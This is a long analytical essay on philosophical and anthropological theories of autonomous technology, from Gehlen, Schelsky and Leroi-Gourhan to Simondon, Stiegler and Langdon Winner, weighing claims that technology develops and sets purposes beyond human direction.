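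Anders's other well-known idea is "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel at having been born rather than designed, as their products are. The political theorist Elke Schwarz applies it to AI in Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* (2026). In Schwarz's account, people come to measure themselves by the speed, precision and improvability of machines, and so see themselves as the weakest link. Schwarz also quotes Anders on computers that "assume responsibility" while people stand by and wash their hands. If people do revise their standards this way, that is good evidence for the adaptation claim. Handing over responsibility is different, because an employer who lets a program choose whom to hire has chosen to rely on it, even if the employer does not feel responsible.

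Gehlen disputed Anders's claim that people feel shame before their machines. According to the German philosophy magazine der blaue reiter, he thought people respond to machines with fascination, and the delight that people of all ages take in new technical toys seems to support his view. He also played down the novelty of the nuclear bomb, since the hand axe had been both a tool and a weapon. Anders answered that a hydrogen bomb has no good use. Soviet engineers did put out a burning gas well with a nuclear explosion in 1966, but no country keeps a nuclear arsenal for that purpose.

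### Gehlen: from missing organs to self-regulating machines

Anders and Gehlen shared a starting point. e-flux's *Unworldliness* reports that Anders, against Heidegger, thought people begin without a world in which they are at home. Gehlen (1957) gives a biological version of this idea in *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter* (translated as *Man in the Age of Technology*). He argues that human beings lack specialised organs and reliable instincts, so no environment suits them by nature and they survive only by altering whatever surroundings they find.

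They do this in three ways. They make substitutes for organs they lack, such as weapons in place of claws. They strengthen the organs they have, using a stone to hit harder than a fist can and a microscope to see more than the naked eye can. And they relieve their organs of work, as when a cart saves them from dragging loads. An aeroplane does all three, because it supplies missing wings, outperforms any flying animal and spares the passenger the effort of travelling.

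Gehlen then describes a long shift from replacing organs to replacing living things. Metal and concrete replaced wood, aniline dyes replaced indigo, and engines replaced animals. As long as people depended on timber and draught animals, their material culture could grow only as fast as trees and livestock did. Coal and oil removed that limit. Gehlen explains the shift with an idea from the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who held that the human intellect grasps lifeless matter much better than life. On this view, engineers made the most progress in work that involved living things the least.

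Gehlen thinks that by the twentieth century science, technology and industry had come to depend on one another. Physicists need cyclotrons and calculating machines, engineers need physics, and firms pay for laboratories to have something to sell. He thinks it makes no sense to ask whether research, the factory or the sales organisation is the foundation of the drug industry. Heidegger had also noticed that physics depends on apparatus, but he dismissed this as a correct fact that explained nothing. Gehlen thinks this mutual dependence explains a great deal, because it allows science, technology and industry to keep growing without anyone directing them. That growth still depends on funders, however, as does Ellul's self-augmentation.

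Gehlen argues that a deeper drive keeps people developing technology. They are fascinated by regular, self-repeating motion, in the stars as much as in engines, because their own bodies and habits work the same way. For most of history they tried to influence such rhythms by magic. Gehlen takes a sequence of three stages of technology from the engineer Hermann Schmidt. With a tool, the user supplies both the strength and the thought. An engine replaces the user's strength, and an automatic device replaces the thought as well. His example of an automatic device is a water heater with a thermostat, which measures its own result and corrects it. He also considered a self-steering car technically conceivable. He says single inventions have ordinary technical explanations, but the whole development follows a logic that people pursued consistently without being aware of it.

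That is the development claim on a very large scale. Schmidt believed that any group of people would instinctively repeat the process under the same conditions. But Gehlen himself notes that the old civilisations of South America had neither carts nor potter's wheels, although they had elaborate states and religions. He mentions this to show how abstract an invention the wheel is. It also shows that people with a supposedly universal drive to relieve their muscles can go thousands of years without one of the most useful means of doing so. The steep Andes and the lack of strong draught animals may explain the absence of carts, but if so, local conditions explain much of what Gehlen attributes to instinct.

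Gehlen's biology is also doubtful. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, older than any known fossil of the human genus. If tools let their early users survive with weaker teeth and jaws, some of the defects that Gehlen treats as the cause of technology are among its results. That would strengthen his claim that people cannot live without technology but weaken his account of how they came to need it.

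Gehlen wrote that culture cannot survive beside the apparatus of modern society, and that people can rescue it only by bringing it into that apparatus. His model is law, where anyone who pursues an advantage methodically and for a long time needs the trust of others, and so has to make some concessions to justice. He admired only people who could make the finer values count in the daily running of an institution, which assumes that somebody inside it has room to act.

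### Schelsky: government by factual constraint

Schelsky left much less room for political choice. In *Der Mensch in der wissenschaftlichen Zivilisation* ("Man in Scientific Civilisation"), Schelsky (1961) described a "technical state" in which nobody really rules. The political scientist Greven (1987) quotes and criticises the central passage in *"Technischer Staat" als Ideologie und Utopie*. Schelsky argued that some people used to rule others through political norms and laws, but that in a scientific civilisation factual constraints (*Sachgesetzlichkeiten*) replace these norms. People produce the constraints through their science and their work, but cannot enact them by a vote or reject them on grounds of conviction. Democracy loses its classical substance because little is left for the will of the people to settle.

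Schelsky argued that a technology needs no justification beyond the fact that it works. The statesman becomes an analyst and planner, and political argument is only a stopgap where the technical state is still imperfect. The Dutch magazine De Gids contrasted this with the older meaning of technocracy, in which an identifiable group, such as engineers, would rule. In the newer sense, a minister with no technical training can be a technocrat if he decides as the systems analysts advise.

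A pay-as-you-go pension scheme is a good test of Schelsky's argument. If c is the contribution rate, b the average pension as a share of the average wage, and P the number of pensioners for W workers, the scheme balances when c = b × P/W. With pensions at half the average wage and one pensioner for every three workers, workers must pay about 17 per cent of their wages. If the population ages until there is one pensioner for every two workers, they must pay 25 per cent, pensions must fall to a third of the average wage, people must retire later, or the state must find money elsewhere. No parliament can change the equation, and to that extent Schelsky is right. But the equation does not determine whether workers, pensioners or taxpayers bear the cost, and parties fight elections over that choice.

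Greven objects that politics decides which values will be binding and how to distribute scarce goods, and that modern technology has not ended the conflicts over either. Technical problems also seldom have one best solution, which is a difficulty for Ellul's notion of efficiency too. Greven complains that Schelsky, who normally insisted on evidence, never tested his basic premise that technology develops by itself. He suggests that the idea is persuasive because officials like to describe a contested choice as the only competent one, and citizens who weren't consulted can easily believe that no one made a choice. He saw some radical critics of technology in the 1980s also place decisions outside politics when they argued that certain risks were too great for ordinary politics, but he thinks somebody has to decide about those risks too.

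### A way of seeing, products, a structure, an administration

Greven extends his criticism of Schelsky to Heidegger, arguing that both treat the results of human practice as a fixed frame around it. But the four writers differ on what has escaped human direction. Heidegger thinks it is a way of seeing, and Schelsky thinks it is an administration. For Anders it is products, and for Gehlen it is the structure that science, technology and industry form together. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing about another. If the nuclear powers scrapped their hydrogen bombs, Anders would lose his main example, but Heidegger would say that the inspectors counting the warheads still saw the world as stock, like everyone else. If a parliament overruled its experts and did well as a result, that would count against Schelsky's view but not Gehlen's, since Gehlen describes a direction that takes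 hundreds of thousands of years to show.

Heidegger and Gehlen also disagree about history. Heidegger's argument requires a break between the windmill and the power station, whereas Gehlen sees one tendency running from the flint knife to the thermostat. If Gehlen is right, people have always treated nature as something to use, and enframing is a late and thorough form of that habit.

None of the four gives much support to the action claim, that particular machines act on aims no person set. Heidegger denies machines any autonomy, Schelsky is concerned with officials, and Anders describes people handing responsibility to computers. Gehlen quotes three stages from Schmidt. Even in the last, when the automatic device needs neither human strength nor human thought, it fulfils a purpose "that we have set ourselves".

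## Anthropologists who give technology its own line of development

Gehlen explained technology by drives that he thought all human beings share. Anthropologists could check such ideas against tools from hundreds of societies, and several concluded that technical change follows an order that no individual sets. The Americans Alfred Kroeber (1876–1960) and Leslie White (1900–1975) looked for this order in culture. The French prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan (1911–1986) looked for it in the materials people work and the tasks they face. Two French philosophers, Gilbert Simondon and Bernard Stiegler, pursued related ideas about machines. None of them shows that technology is wholly independent of culture, and Kroeber and Leroi-Gourhan supply some good evidence that it isn't.

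### Kroeber: culture as a level of its own

In *The Superorganic*, first published in 1917, Kroeber (2013) argues against people who explained civilisation by heredity, including eugenicists, who hoped to improve nations by selective breeding. He points out that the front legs of birds' ancestors became wings and could no longer grasp, whereas people built aeroplanes and kept their hands. Similarly, an animal species that moves to the Arctic develops heavier fur, but people there build closed houses and their babies are still born without fur. Human life can therefore change enormously through culture while human bodies stay the same. Culture exists only in people's minds, but each person receives it from others.

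Kroeber derives a theory of invention from this. He argues that large populations produce gifted people at about the same rate everywhere. Athens achieved far more in 450 BC than in 550 BC, though a century is much too short for the heredity of the Athenians to have changed enough to explain it. Talented people must have been there both times, so the difference lay in the culture available to them. Kroeber writes that a hundred Aristotles among cave dwellers would have done less for science than a dozen plodding researchers of the twentieth century. In his view, whether a gifted person invents the bow or the cannon depends on the civilisation. He supports this with a long list of inventions that several people made independently at about the same time.

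Kroeber thought that once a culture has reached a certain state, somebody in it will make certain inventions. He did not think these inventions were fated from the beginning of time, since a culture with a different history would have produced others. His idea of culture includes much more than tools. He thought that Islam, for instance, had held back painting and sculpture on three continents for a thousand years. So he supports only half of the development claim. In his view, inventions do not depend on any one inventor, but they do depend on religion and custom as well as on existing technology.

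Kroeber's treatment of Gregor Mendel shows a weakness in the theory. Mendel published his laws of heredity in the 1860s, but biologists took no notice until others rediscovered them in 1900. Kroeber concludes that the discovery belongs to 1900, the only time anyone could have made it. But Mendel had already made it, in a culture that was supposedly not ready. The state of biology determined when others could use Mendel's work, and Kroeber can keep his theory only by dating a discovery from its acceptance.

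The linguist Edward Sapir replied to Kroeber within the year. In *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?*, he asks whether the law in New Orleans would be what it is if Napoleon had never lived, and remarks that Kroeber had shrewdly taken his examples from inventions and scientific theories. This is a serious objection to Kroeber's view of history as a whole, but a weaker one to his view of technology, because a rival inventor is much more likely to come up with the same telephone than a rival general is to build the same empire. But even if someone else would have made the same invention, governments and churches, which are also part of culture, might have been able to prevent it.

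### White: energy and efficiency

White, who taught at the University of Michigan, divided culture into three layers. Technology is at the bottom, social systems rest on it, and beliefs rest on both. As the University of Alabama's *American Materialism* explains, he treated technology as the main determining factor because human beings, like other animals, need material means to deal with their surroundings. People have to eat and keep warm before they can do anything else. They organise themselves to use the tools that feed and warm them, and their beliefs reflect the way of life that results.

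In *The Science of Culture* (1949), White put the growth of culture into a formula:

E × T → C

In White's formula, C = E × T, E is the energy a society harnesses per head each year, T is the efficiency of its tools, and C is its degree of cultural development. Suppose that farmers harness 10 units of energy per head, and that their tools turn a fifth of it into useful work. C is then 10 × 0.2 = 2. If they acquire oxen and double the energy, C rises to 4. Doubling their efficiency with better ploughs instead would also raise C to 4, and both improvements together would raise it to 8. The formula isn't specific to human beings, which may be why *Xenology*, a book about possible extraterrestrial civilisations, warmly recommends White's theory.

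The formula leaves out who gets the energy and what they do with it. Two societies would both score 4 even if every household had a share of the oxen in one and a single landlord owned them all in the other. The score would also be the same whether people spent the energy on irrigation or on siege engines. Law, language and mathematics count only if they affect energy or tools. Measuring T also raises Ellul's difficulty with efficiency, because there is no common unit for comparing a ploughed field with a hymn.

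Marshall Sahlins, an anthropologist who had studied under White, also found a problem with E. In a recollection that CB (2022) quotes on a blog, Sahlins says White credited the progress of the Neolithic, the age of the first farmers, to domesticated plants and animals, which he said raised energy per head. Sahlins objected that energy per head was the same as in the Old Stone Age, because people still did most mechanical work with their own bodies. White could have answered that a wheat field captures more sunlight for human use than a forest does, but most of that gain fed more people rather than giving each person more energy.

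CB suggests fixing the formula by counting total energy instead of energy per head. This creates a worse problem, because a society could then advance simply by having more children. If each person harnesses 2 units with equally good tools, a thousand farmers would score five times as high as two hundred hunters.

White put technology at the base of culture because people need food in order to have a religion, but it doesn't follow that how they get their food determines which religion they have. In medieval Spain, for example, Christian and Muslim peasants worked the land with similar ploughs and oxen.

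If White were right about the three layers, his theory would support the adaptation claim, since social aims and beliefs would change to suit the technology. His formula does not support the development claim, because it does not explain why E or T rises. A government that dams a river to make electricity, for example, raises E on purpose. White also held, as a separate thesis, that people have no control over their civilisation, and he called the belief that they do an anthropocentric illusion.

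### Leroi-Gourhan: the tendency and the fact

Leroi-Gourhan studied tools by chipping flint, shooting with bows and questioning craftsmen in Japan and France, and he collected some forty thousand index cards on techniques from around the world. In *André Leroi-Gourhan on Technology*, a selection of his writings from 1936 to 1962, Leroi-Gourhan (2025) distinguishes the technical tendency from the technical fact. The tendency is the general direction in which tools develop, and it is predictable because the material and the task leave people only a few workable methods. A technical fact is a particular tool in a particular society, which nobody can predict because it also depends on local materials, habits, neighbours and beliefs.

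His example is the spear-thrower, a stick or small board that lengthens the thrower's arm. The user holds one end and fits the spear against a hook at the other. Devices that fit this general description appear in Ice Age Europe, Australia, Melanesia, the Arctic and the Americas before Columbus. He adds detail in what he calls degrees. At the second degree, the Australian thrower is an oval board with a knob, and the American one is a roughly rectangular board with grooves. At the third, the board has a place for the fingers in the western Arctic, while many users in the east have replaced the hook with a hole. By the fifth, the finger marks are deep in central and northern Alaska, and the board has parallel edges in the south. The physics of throwing explains why so many peoples used spear-throwers, but it cannot explain why the designs differ from one stretch of Alaskan coast to the next.

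Leroi-Gourhan therefore warned historians that two peoples who both have spear-throwers may never have met, because each may have solved the same problem independently. Only shared details at the later degrees, preferably across many kinds of object, are good evidence of contact.

Leroi-Gourhan argues for the tendency most fully with the adze, an axe-like tool with its blade set crosswise to the handle. Someone shaping a log has to lift off chips along the grain. The cutting edge must therefore lie across the grain, or the log will split, and the handle has to keep the worker's fingers clear of the wood. A tool that meets these conditions will be close to an adze. The Ainu of northern Japan hewed wood with knives instead, but knives and sabres were the only steel tools that Japanese traders had brought them. Leroi-Gourhan concludes that the great majority of peoples who could have had the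 adze did have it.

A scholar has to establish what materials and skills a people had before judging whether it "could have" had adzes. Otherwise any people without adzes can be counted as unable to have them, and no exception is possible. Classification causes a second difficulty. Leroi-Gourhan admits that the first degree of a fact corresponds to its function, and that the divisions between functions come from the scholar's own logic. Depending on how strictly the scholar defines the spear-thrower, it is found on several continents or on only one island. Part of the tendency's universality therefore comes from the definition, but the definition doesn't explain why Australians and Alaskans both put a hook on the end of a stick.

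This is the best support any of these writers gives the development claim, but it concerns the direction and order of development, not its dates. People have to know the wheel before they can make gears, but they may know it for a very long time without making any. His evidence does not fit the adoption claim well either. He reports that the ox-drawn plough succeeded at once with some peoples and failed completely with others, and that inventors' neighbours sometimes did not adopt an invention that took hold much farther away. He explains this by the "technical milieu", meaning the skills and needs that a group already has. Later anthropologists, including Pierre Lemonnier, Bryan Pfaffenberger and Tim Ingold, gave local choices and meanings much more weight than he did.

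### From teeth to punched cards

Leroi-Gourhan was most interested in the long-term trend towards externalisation, the transfer of functions from the human body to things outside it. Gehlen had begun with tools, engines and automatic devices, but Leroi-Gourhan (1964), in *Gesture and Program*, a chapter of his book *Gesture and Speech*, begins with apes, which cut with their incisors and crush with their molars. Once human ancestors walked upright, their hands were free to do this work with a sharpened pebble. At first the hand moved the tool directly, but the spear-thrower and crossbow took over part of the movement. Animals, water and wind then replaced much of the muscular effort, and steam later replaced more. In the nineteenth century a worker still had to stoke the engine, feed it material and correct its mistakes. Automatic machines took over many of these jobs, and by the 1960s some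 could check their own temperature and speed and correct what they were doing.

In the next chapter, *The Expanding Memory*, he tells a similar story about knowledge. Before writing, elders, bards and priests remembered what a group needed to know beyond its everyday skills. The first scribes recorded debts, dynasties and penalties, and left crafts such as metalworking to be passed on by word of mouth and example. Readers of manuscripts still had to know a text well enough to find their way around it. After the invention of printing, there were far too many books for readers to know them that well, so publishers added summaries, indexes and tables of contents. A card index also let its user rearrange the information by author, place or date, but somebody still had to look through the cards.

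Punched cards removed even this task. Each hole stood for the answer to a possible question, and a sorting machine picked out the cards that matched. Electronic machines could also compare the results, weigh them and calculate with them. *The Expanding Memory* predicted that such machines would soon overtake the human brain in memory and rational judgment. Leroi-Gourhan compared anyone who doubted this to an archer laughing at the idea of a crossbow.

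The sequence looks smooth partly because Leroi-Gourhan picked the devices that fit it. His own dates show that one device did not automatically lead to the next. Joseph Jacquard used punched cards to control looms at the beginning of the nineteenth century, and Leroi-Gourhan finds it curious that people took more than another century to sort documents on the same principle. Presumably, no office or library before then had enough paper to make the expense worthwhile.

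In a 1960 essay, Leroi-Gourhan called the fear that techniques were overtaking humanity an illusion. He wrote that every generation rethinks Plato but learns techniques in whatever state it finds them, so techniques have been ahead of individuals since the first stone tools. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the layman's ignorance of technology is new. His examples in *Gesture and Program*, four years later, are less comforting. He described industrial workers whose movements only filled the gaps in what a machine could do, at the machine's pace, and he feared that people who no longer worked with their hands would lose part of their ability to think. The workers had adapted to the machines, but it is less clear that anyone's aims had changed to suit them, since the owners who set the pace still wanted more output.

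He does not support the action claim, even though he takes thinking machines seriously. He argues that the nightmare of robots hunting people will come true only if other people have set the robots to do it.

### Simondon on machines that hold together

Leroi-Gourhan compares machines with animals so often that a reader may start to think of machines as another branch of nature. Guchet (2008), in *Évolution technique et objectivité technique chez Leroi-Gourhan et Simondon*, asks whether a theory of technical evolution implies this. For Simondon (1924–1989), it does not. In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), he argued that a machine can become more like a living thing in how its parts depend on one another, but that it begins as an assembly of separate ideas and always keeps some traces of that origin.

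Simondon called the process concretisation. In an early petrol engine, each part has one job and ideally does not affect the others. The cylinder heads of early air-cooled engines had metal fins only to carry off heat. In later engines the fins also act as ribs that keep the head from bending under the pressure of the burning gas. This allows the head to be thinner, and because heat passes more easily through a thinner wall, strengthening the head also helps to cool it. Simondon thought that combining functions in this way was real technical progress, unlike adding accessories to suit customers.

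Concretisation makes the development claim more precise. Once engineers have a basic engine, they can learn a good deal about what to improve next from the ways its parts interfere with each other. But somebody has to imagine the improved engine, in which fins have become ribs, before it exists. Simondon also saw that buyers affect the pace of improvement. He thought the private car had so much social meaning that it was poorly suited to technical progress, and that its real improvements came from neighbouring fields such as aviation. If he was right, work on the same engineering problem can advance quickly in one market and slowly in another, and culture influences the direction of technology.

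Simondon did not see technology itself as a threat. He blamed alienation, the sense that machines are foreign and hostile powers, on ignorance of what machines are and how they work. He criticized people who admired works of art but treated machines as either mere tools or dangerous robots. He thought the best machines were those that could respond to outside information, rather than fully automatic ones, with people coordinating them as a conductor coordinates an orchestra. His view contradicts the action claim. It also suggests technical education as a remedy, which Ellul would have dismissed as more technique.

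Understanding machines has limits as a remedy. Marx had traced the worker's alienation to the owner's control of the factory. Simondon thought that explanation too narrow, because a banker who owns machines may understand them no better than the person who operates them. He was right about understanding, but a mechanic who knows a machine perfectly can still lose her job to it, and her knowledge won't give her a say in whether the firm buys it.

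### Stiegler: people and tools make each other

Stiegler (1952–2020) brought the two French accounts together in *Technics and Time, 1* (1994). As Johnson (2022) explains, he took a model of technical evolution from Leroi-Gourhan's early anthropology and combined it with readings of Simondon, Heidegger and the historian Bertrand Gille. He used Leroi-Gourhan's later work on prehistory to support a larger thesis, that the human and the technical determine each other.

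Suppose a toolmaker dies and leaves a flint knife. Her children never saw her make it, but they can learn something of how she worked from its shape. Stiegler thought that this kind of memory, held outside genes and brains, made human beings human, so that no one was fully human before there were tools. His thesis is a problem for Ellul's view that human autonomy loses whatever technical autonomy gains, and vice versa. If tools helped to form human freedom, more technology need not mean less freedom.

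Stiegler did worry that technical systems now change faster than societies can adjust. That comes close to the adaptation claim, and his theory makes the claim plausible by explaining how tools can become part of people's habits and memories. But people can abandon a technique that formed them. European merchants who had learned to calculate with Roman numerals and counting boards changed to Arabic numerals and written sums. Ellul would have expected them to adopt the more powerful technique, but the change took several centuries, and in 1299 the money changers' guild in Florence banned its members from using the new figures in their accounts.

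## Winner: how technical systems come to set their own purposes

Political scientists study modern power by asking who governs, much as a historian can ask who belonged to the Florentine money changers' guild that banned Arabic numerals and what they stood to gain. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner accepts that question but thinks we should also ask what governs. He wants to know whether keeping large technical systems working requires so much that the people in office have little left to decide, whoever they are.

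In a country that runs its hospitals, water pumps and trains on electricity, a socialist energy minister and a conservative one will both look for more power if engineers warn that supply will fall short next winter. Winner calls this technocracy. As in Schelsky's technical state, experts need not hold office, and Winner adds that ordinary politicians and voters can see for themselves what the system requires. He disagrees with Ellul, who expected a central state to end up coordinating all techniques. Winner thinks the big systems are strong enough to resist central control, and that the state adjusts to them more than they adjust to it.

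In a shortage, the minister can still build power stations, import electricity, pay for insulation or let prices rise, and the two parties may well differ over which to choose. Winner has to show that technical systems shape these choices too. He does so with the ideas of drift, the technological imperative and reverse adaptation.

### Drift and the technological imperative

Drift is technical change that goes in many directions at once and has consequences nobody intended. Winner's best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s they bought snowmobiles to replace skis and sleds. They could now round up the reindeer in a single operation, so nobody stayed close to the animals through the winter, and tame herds went wild. The herds also shrank, possibly because the roundups strained pregnant females. The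 machines cost money to buy and run, many families had to sell their animals, and a community of near equals soon became unequal. Although the herders had a clear purpose in buying snowmobiles, none of them chose the inequality that followed.

Winner admits that uncertain consequences are nothing new, since the Athenian statesman Solon warned about them. But he objects that people excuse too much by calling consequences "unintended." Anyone could have predicted that cities full of engines would be loud, but nobody had planned to keep them quiet. People expect inventions to do more than their makers intended, and they call the extra effects progress, so they tolerate the bad surprises for the sake of the good ones. By the time the people who lose out realize it, the change is in place and they can only ask for compensation.

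Drift shows that nobody is directing technology, but not that nobody could. Winner writes that until recently hardly anyone had thought of taking precautions before a new technology came into use. Medicines are a large exception. From 1938 American law required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. In the early 1960s a government reviewer, Frances Kelsey, used that requirement to keep thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the American market.

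The technological imperative is the need to supply whatever a device depends on, such as fuel and roads for cars, and often to rearrange the device's surroundings to suit it. In an example Winner borrows from the historian David Landes, textile machines needed steam engines, the engines needed coal and iron, and making iron took more coal. Moving these goods required railways and steamships, which also needed iron. An imperative can also create a scarcity, as when hearts became scarce only after surgeons learned to transplant them.

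As with the car, people can escape these requirements by giving up the result. Surgeons generally take hearts from patients whose brains have died but whose hearts are still beating, and Japanese law did not recognise brain death until 1997. After a heart transplant in 1968 led to a murder investigation, Japan went without the operation for about thirty years before eventually adopting it, even though it was a rich country with capable surgeons.

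### Reverse adaptation and the school test

In reverse adaptation, people adjust their ends to suit the means they have, although they usually picture themselves choosing a goal, then a tool, and then judging the result by the goal. Mars Hill Audio, introducing an excerpt from Winner's book, notes that the sociologist Robert Merton had also remarked that technique turns means into ends. Winner explains that a general wish can become a wish for the equipment that serves it, so that wanting to get about becomes wanting a car, and then wanting the state to maintain the motorways. He also argues that standards that suit machines spread to other activities. Speed-reading courses, for instance, aim at more words per minute, although some readers would rather stop and think.

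His example from education shows the steps more clearly. American colleges wanted to compare applicants from thousands of schools, and a central examination marked by computer let them do this cheaply. But such a test records only what a student can show in about four hours by pencilling in squares on a sheet. Since a good score helped students get into college, many spent most of their last school year practising the kinds of question they expected, which did not include writing. An official of the testing organisation reported that teachers had said schools would stop valuing writing if the test did not require it.

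The scores would not reveal the loss. Suppose a class spends five hours a week on reading and five on writing, and learns one unit of either per hour. If the teacher moves three hours from writing to reading, the pupils still learn ten units a week, but their learning in reading, which is all the test measures, rises from five units to eight. The school appears to have improved by 60 per cent, and a head teacher who relies on the scores will recommend the same change to other schools.

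The later history of the SAT, the main admissions test, partly supports Winner. In 2001 the president of the University of California proposed to stop requiring the test, and in 2005 the organisation that owned it added an essay. Les Perelman, who taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, soon found that longer essays got higher marks almost regardless of content, which gave teachers a reason to coach for length. The owner made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it for most students in 2021. The essay introduced a new distortion, as Winner would expect, but the university, a large customer, had been able to get the test changed.

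The example is also better evidence of what teachers did than of what they wanted. Teachers who complained that writing was neglected still cared about it. The profession's aims might not change until pupils who grew up with such tests became teachers.

### Five ways to secure a system's ends

Winner argues that large systems as a whole undergo the same reversal. In his account, a technical system gains control of the markets, governments and people's needs that are supposed to direct it from outside. He often writes as if systems had plans of their own, but he defines a system as a large collection of people and machines in which the people think and act. His five patterns can therefore be restated as things that people in such organisations do.

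Winner, following Galbraith, argues that technical systems control their markets. A car manufacturer that plans years ahead cannot risk a sudden rise in the price of steel, so it may buy its supplier, use its size to dictate terms to smaller firms, or sign long contracts that fix prices and quantities. Galbraith's examples include General Motors and U.S. Steel. This control turned out to be weaker than either writer thought. By 1980 Japanese manufacturers had about a fifth of the American car market, and Chrysler was relying on government loan guarantees.

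Technical systems influence their regulators. Winner mentions the railways, oil companies, food and drug producers and electricity companies, which often came to dominate the agencies that were supposed to supervise them. He thinks the best examples are public bodies such as the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways and could largely write its own instructions. The evidence for this is good, but such influence can fail. In 1978 Congress began to abolish federal control of air fares and routes, although most of the big airlines wanted to keep it.

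When technical organisations finish their original work, they look for a new mission. After the Moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle, expeditions to Mars, colonies in space and a new kind of aircraft. Winner observes that the argument was always that the country should not break up such a fine organisation of people and equipment. NASA got its shuttle, and the search for a mission saved the agency. But the agency had to cancel its last three planned Moon landings, and its share of federal spending fell from more than 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent in the mid-1970s.

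Technical systems create the needs they serve, mainly by advertising. Winner does not call these needs false, because a man who says he must have an automatic garage door opener does feel the need. But his need is not independent of the system, since he feels it largely because a system "needed that need to be needed." The need is therefore a poor guide for the system, though how poor depends on how well advertising works. Ford promoted its Edsel car heavily in 1957 but withdrew it two years later because too few people wanted it.

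Finally, they find a crisis that justifies growth. Winner describes two versions, the threat and the shortage. When Congress lost interest in new weapons, the Department of Defense could produce intelligence showing that the country had fallen behind in exactly that area. Electricity companies warned of an energy crisis while spending millions to advertise appliances that used a lot of power. Outsiders find such warnings hard to check because the organisation holds most of the information, but its managers may believe them. In the 1970s a group of public utilities in Washington State began building five nuclear reactors to meet a predicted shortage. Demand grew much more slowly than forecast. The group completed only one reactor, and in 1983 it defaulted on bonds worth 2.25 billion dollars.

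### Systems or managers?

All five patterns could simply result from managers protecting their jobs and budgets. The American charity now called the March of Dimes was founded to fight polio. After a vaccine largely defeated the disease, the charity turned to birth defects instead of closing. It behaved as NASA did, but without NASA's advanced technology. Medieval guilds, with only hand tools, controlled their markets and won favourable laws. Organisations in general seem to have these habits, so they are weak evidence that advanced technology has a special tendency to set its own purposes.

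Winner can accept that managers have ordinary interests. He claims that anyone in the same position would do much the same, because the interests come with the job. Technology gives managers more leverage, since a town can survive the closure of a charity more easily than the failure of its power supply. The people who run the supply can therefore ask for more, and politicians will find it harder to refuse. This argument works well for electricity and water but less well for NASA, since few people's daily lives depended on a Mars expedition.

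If Winner is right, replacing the people in charge should make little difference. One of his examples of reverse adaptation is the persistent campaign for a new American bomber. President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in June 1977, and President Reagan revived it in 1981 and bought a hundred. The decision changed with the president both times, which suggests that who governs matters a good deal. But test flights continued after the cancellation, so an aircraft was ready when a more favourable president took office.

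Winner's own, larger case is the Soviet Union. Lenin wanted workers to run their factories and the division of labour eventually to disappear, but he also wanted electrification and Taylor's methods of timing and organising work. Winner judges that by the 1970s the state had succeeded at production and failed completely at workers' control. He argues that the technical systems it had taken over from capitalism were one important reason for that failure, though he grants that war, economic crisis and the leaders' personalities mattered too. These other causes make it hard to tell how much the technology contributed. Stalin also imposed strict control on collective farms that had few tractors, so Soviet hierarchy did not depend on advanced machinery.

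Winner concedes that his approach is one-sided, since it describes a tendency and leaves out much of what happens in any actual society. He says he went to extremes on purpose. The five patterns are not universal, and market demand also affects what people invent. He suggests measuring how much of the federal budget fits his theory, but does not do it. He keeps the approach because writers who consider every possible cause from the start tend to lose sight of technology altogether. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986), Winner similarly objects that purely social explanations imply that technical things do not matter at all.

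Setting economic forces aside is a sensible way to discover things that other theories have missed, but it cannot show how much those things matter. Winner suggests that economic forces may not be the decisive ones, which he cannot know without examining them.

### Complexity and lost responsibility

Winner thinks experts specialise more as knowledge grows, which makes it harder for them to understand the whole. Some of the complexity is visible, as when a form passes through ten offices, but computers then hide it by handling the steps inside a machine. The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought society could manage without anyone understanding the whole. Each agency would look after its own area, bargain with the others and make small changes. Winner replies that small changes can also add up to harm, as they have in many cities, and that nobody will then know where to start fixing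 it.

Winner takes his main examples from war. In 1966 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that advised the American government, studied the bombing of North Vietnam. Officials had been counting the bridges and roads they destroyed, but had not worked out whether this reduced the North's ability to fight in the South. The institute concluded that the bombing had no measurable effect on that ability. So officials had run a military system for a long time without understanding what it was doing. Yet a fairly small group of analysts found out once somebody asked them to. After that, the complexity of the system did not excuse President Johnson's decision to continue the bombing until 1968.

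On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm wanted to halt the attack on France that his mobilisation order had started. The chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that the plan for moving the army had taken a year to prepare and "cannot be altered." In Winner's telling, the Kaiser did not know enough to stop the mechanism he had started. But Winner also reports evidence from the historian Barbara Tuchman that the army could have changed the plan. Moltke stopped the Kaiser, who could not check whether his general was right. That was still a serious loss of control, but a second expert opinion might have prevented it.

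Winner thinks complex systems also leave no one clearly responsible for what they do. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the trains that took Jews to the death camps, said at his trial that he had been only a small cog. The defence of William Calley, an American officer who took part in the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam, made a similar argument, while his superiors said they had not known what was happening in the field. People could thus use either their closeness to events or their distance from them as an excuse. Winner sees a similar way to avoid responsibility in computing. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, had argued that a programmer who sets up an evolving program may not understand its limits, and so is not fully responsible for what it does.

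The courts rejected the excuses of both Eichmann and Calley and convicted them. The judges in Jerusalem held that responsibility generally increases with distance from the person who kills with his own hands, so blame need not disappear in a large organisation. Winner has better evidence in a presidential panel's study of the Pentagon. The panel often could not discover where officials had made important decisions, and a court cannot convict anyone if it does not know whom to charge.

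### Taking systems apart to learn from them

Because Winner thinks people no longer know what their technical systems require of them, he proposes that they disconnect parts of those systems to find out. He calls this "epistemological Luddism", after the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, though he does not propose breaking machines. A group would agree to do without its cars, televisions or telephones for a time and would record every discomfort and new habit. Its members could then decide whether they wanted the devices back, and on what terms. Institutions could disconnect some of their technical links in the same way. He also suggests that future technologies should be easy for non-experts to understand, easy to change and unlikely to make people dependent on them.

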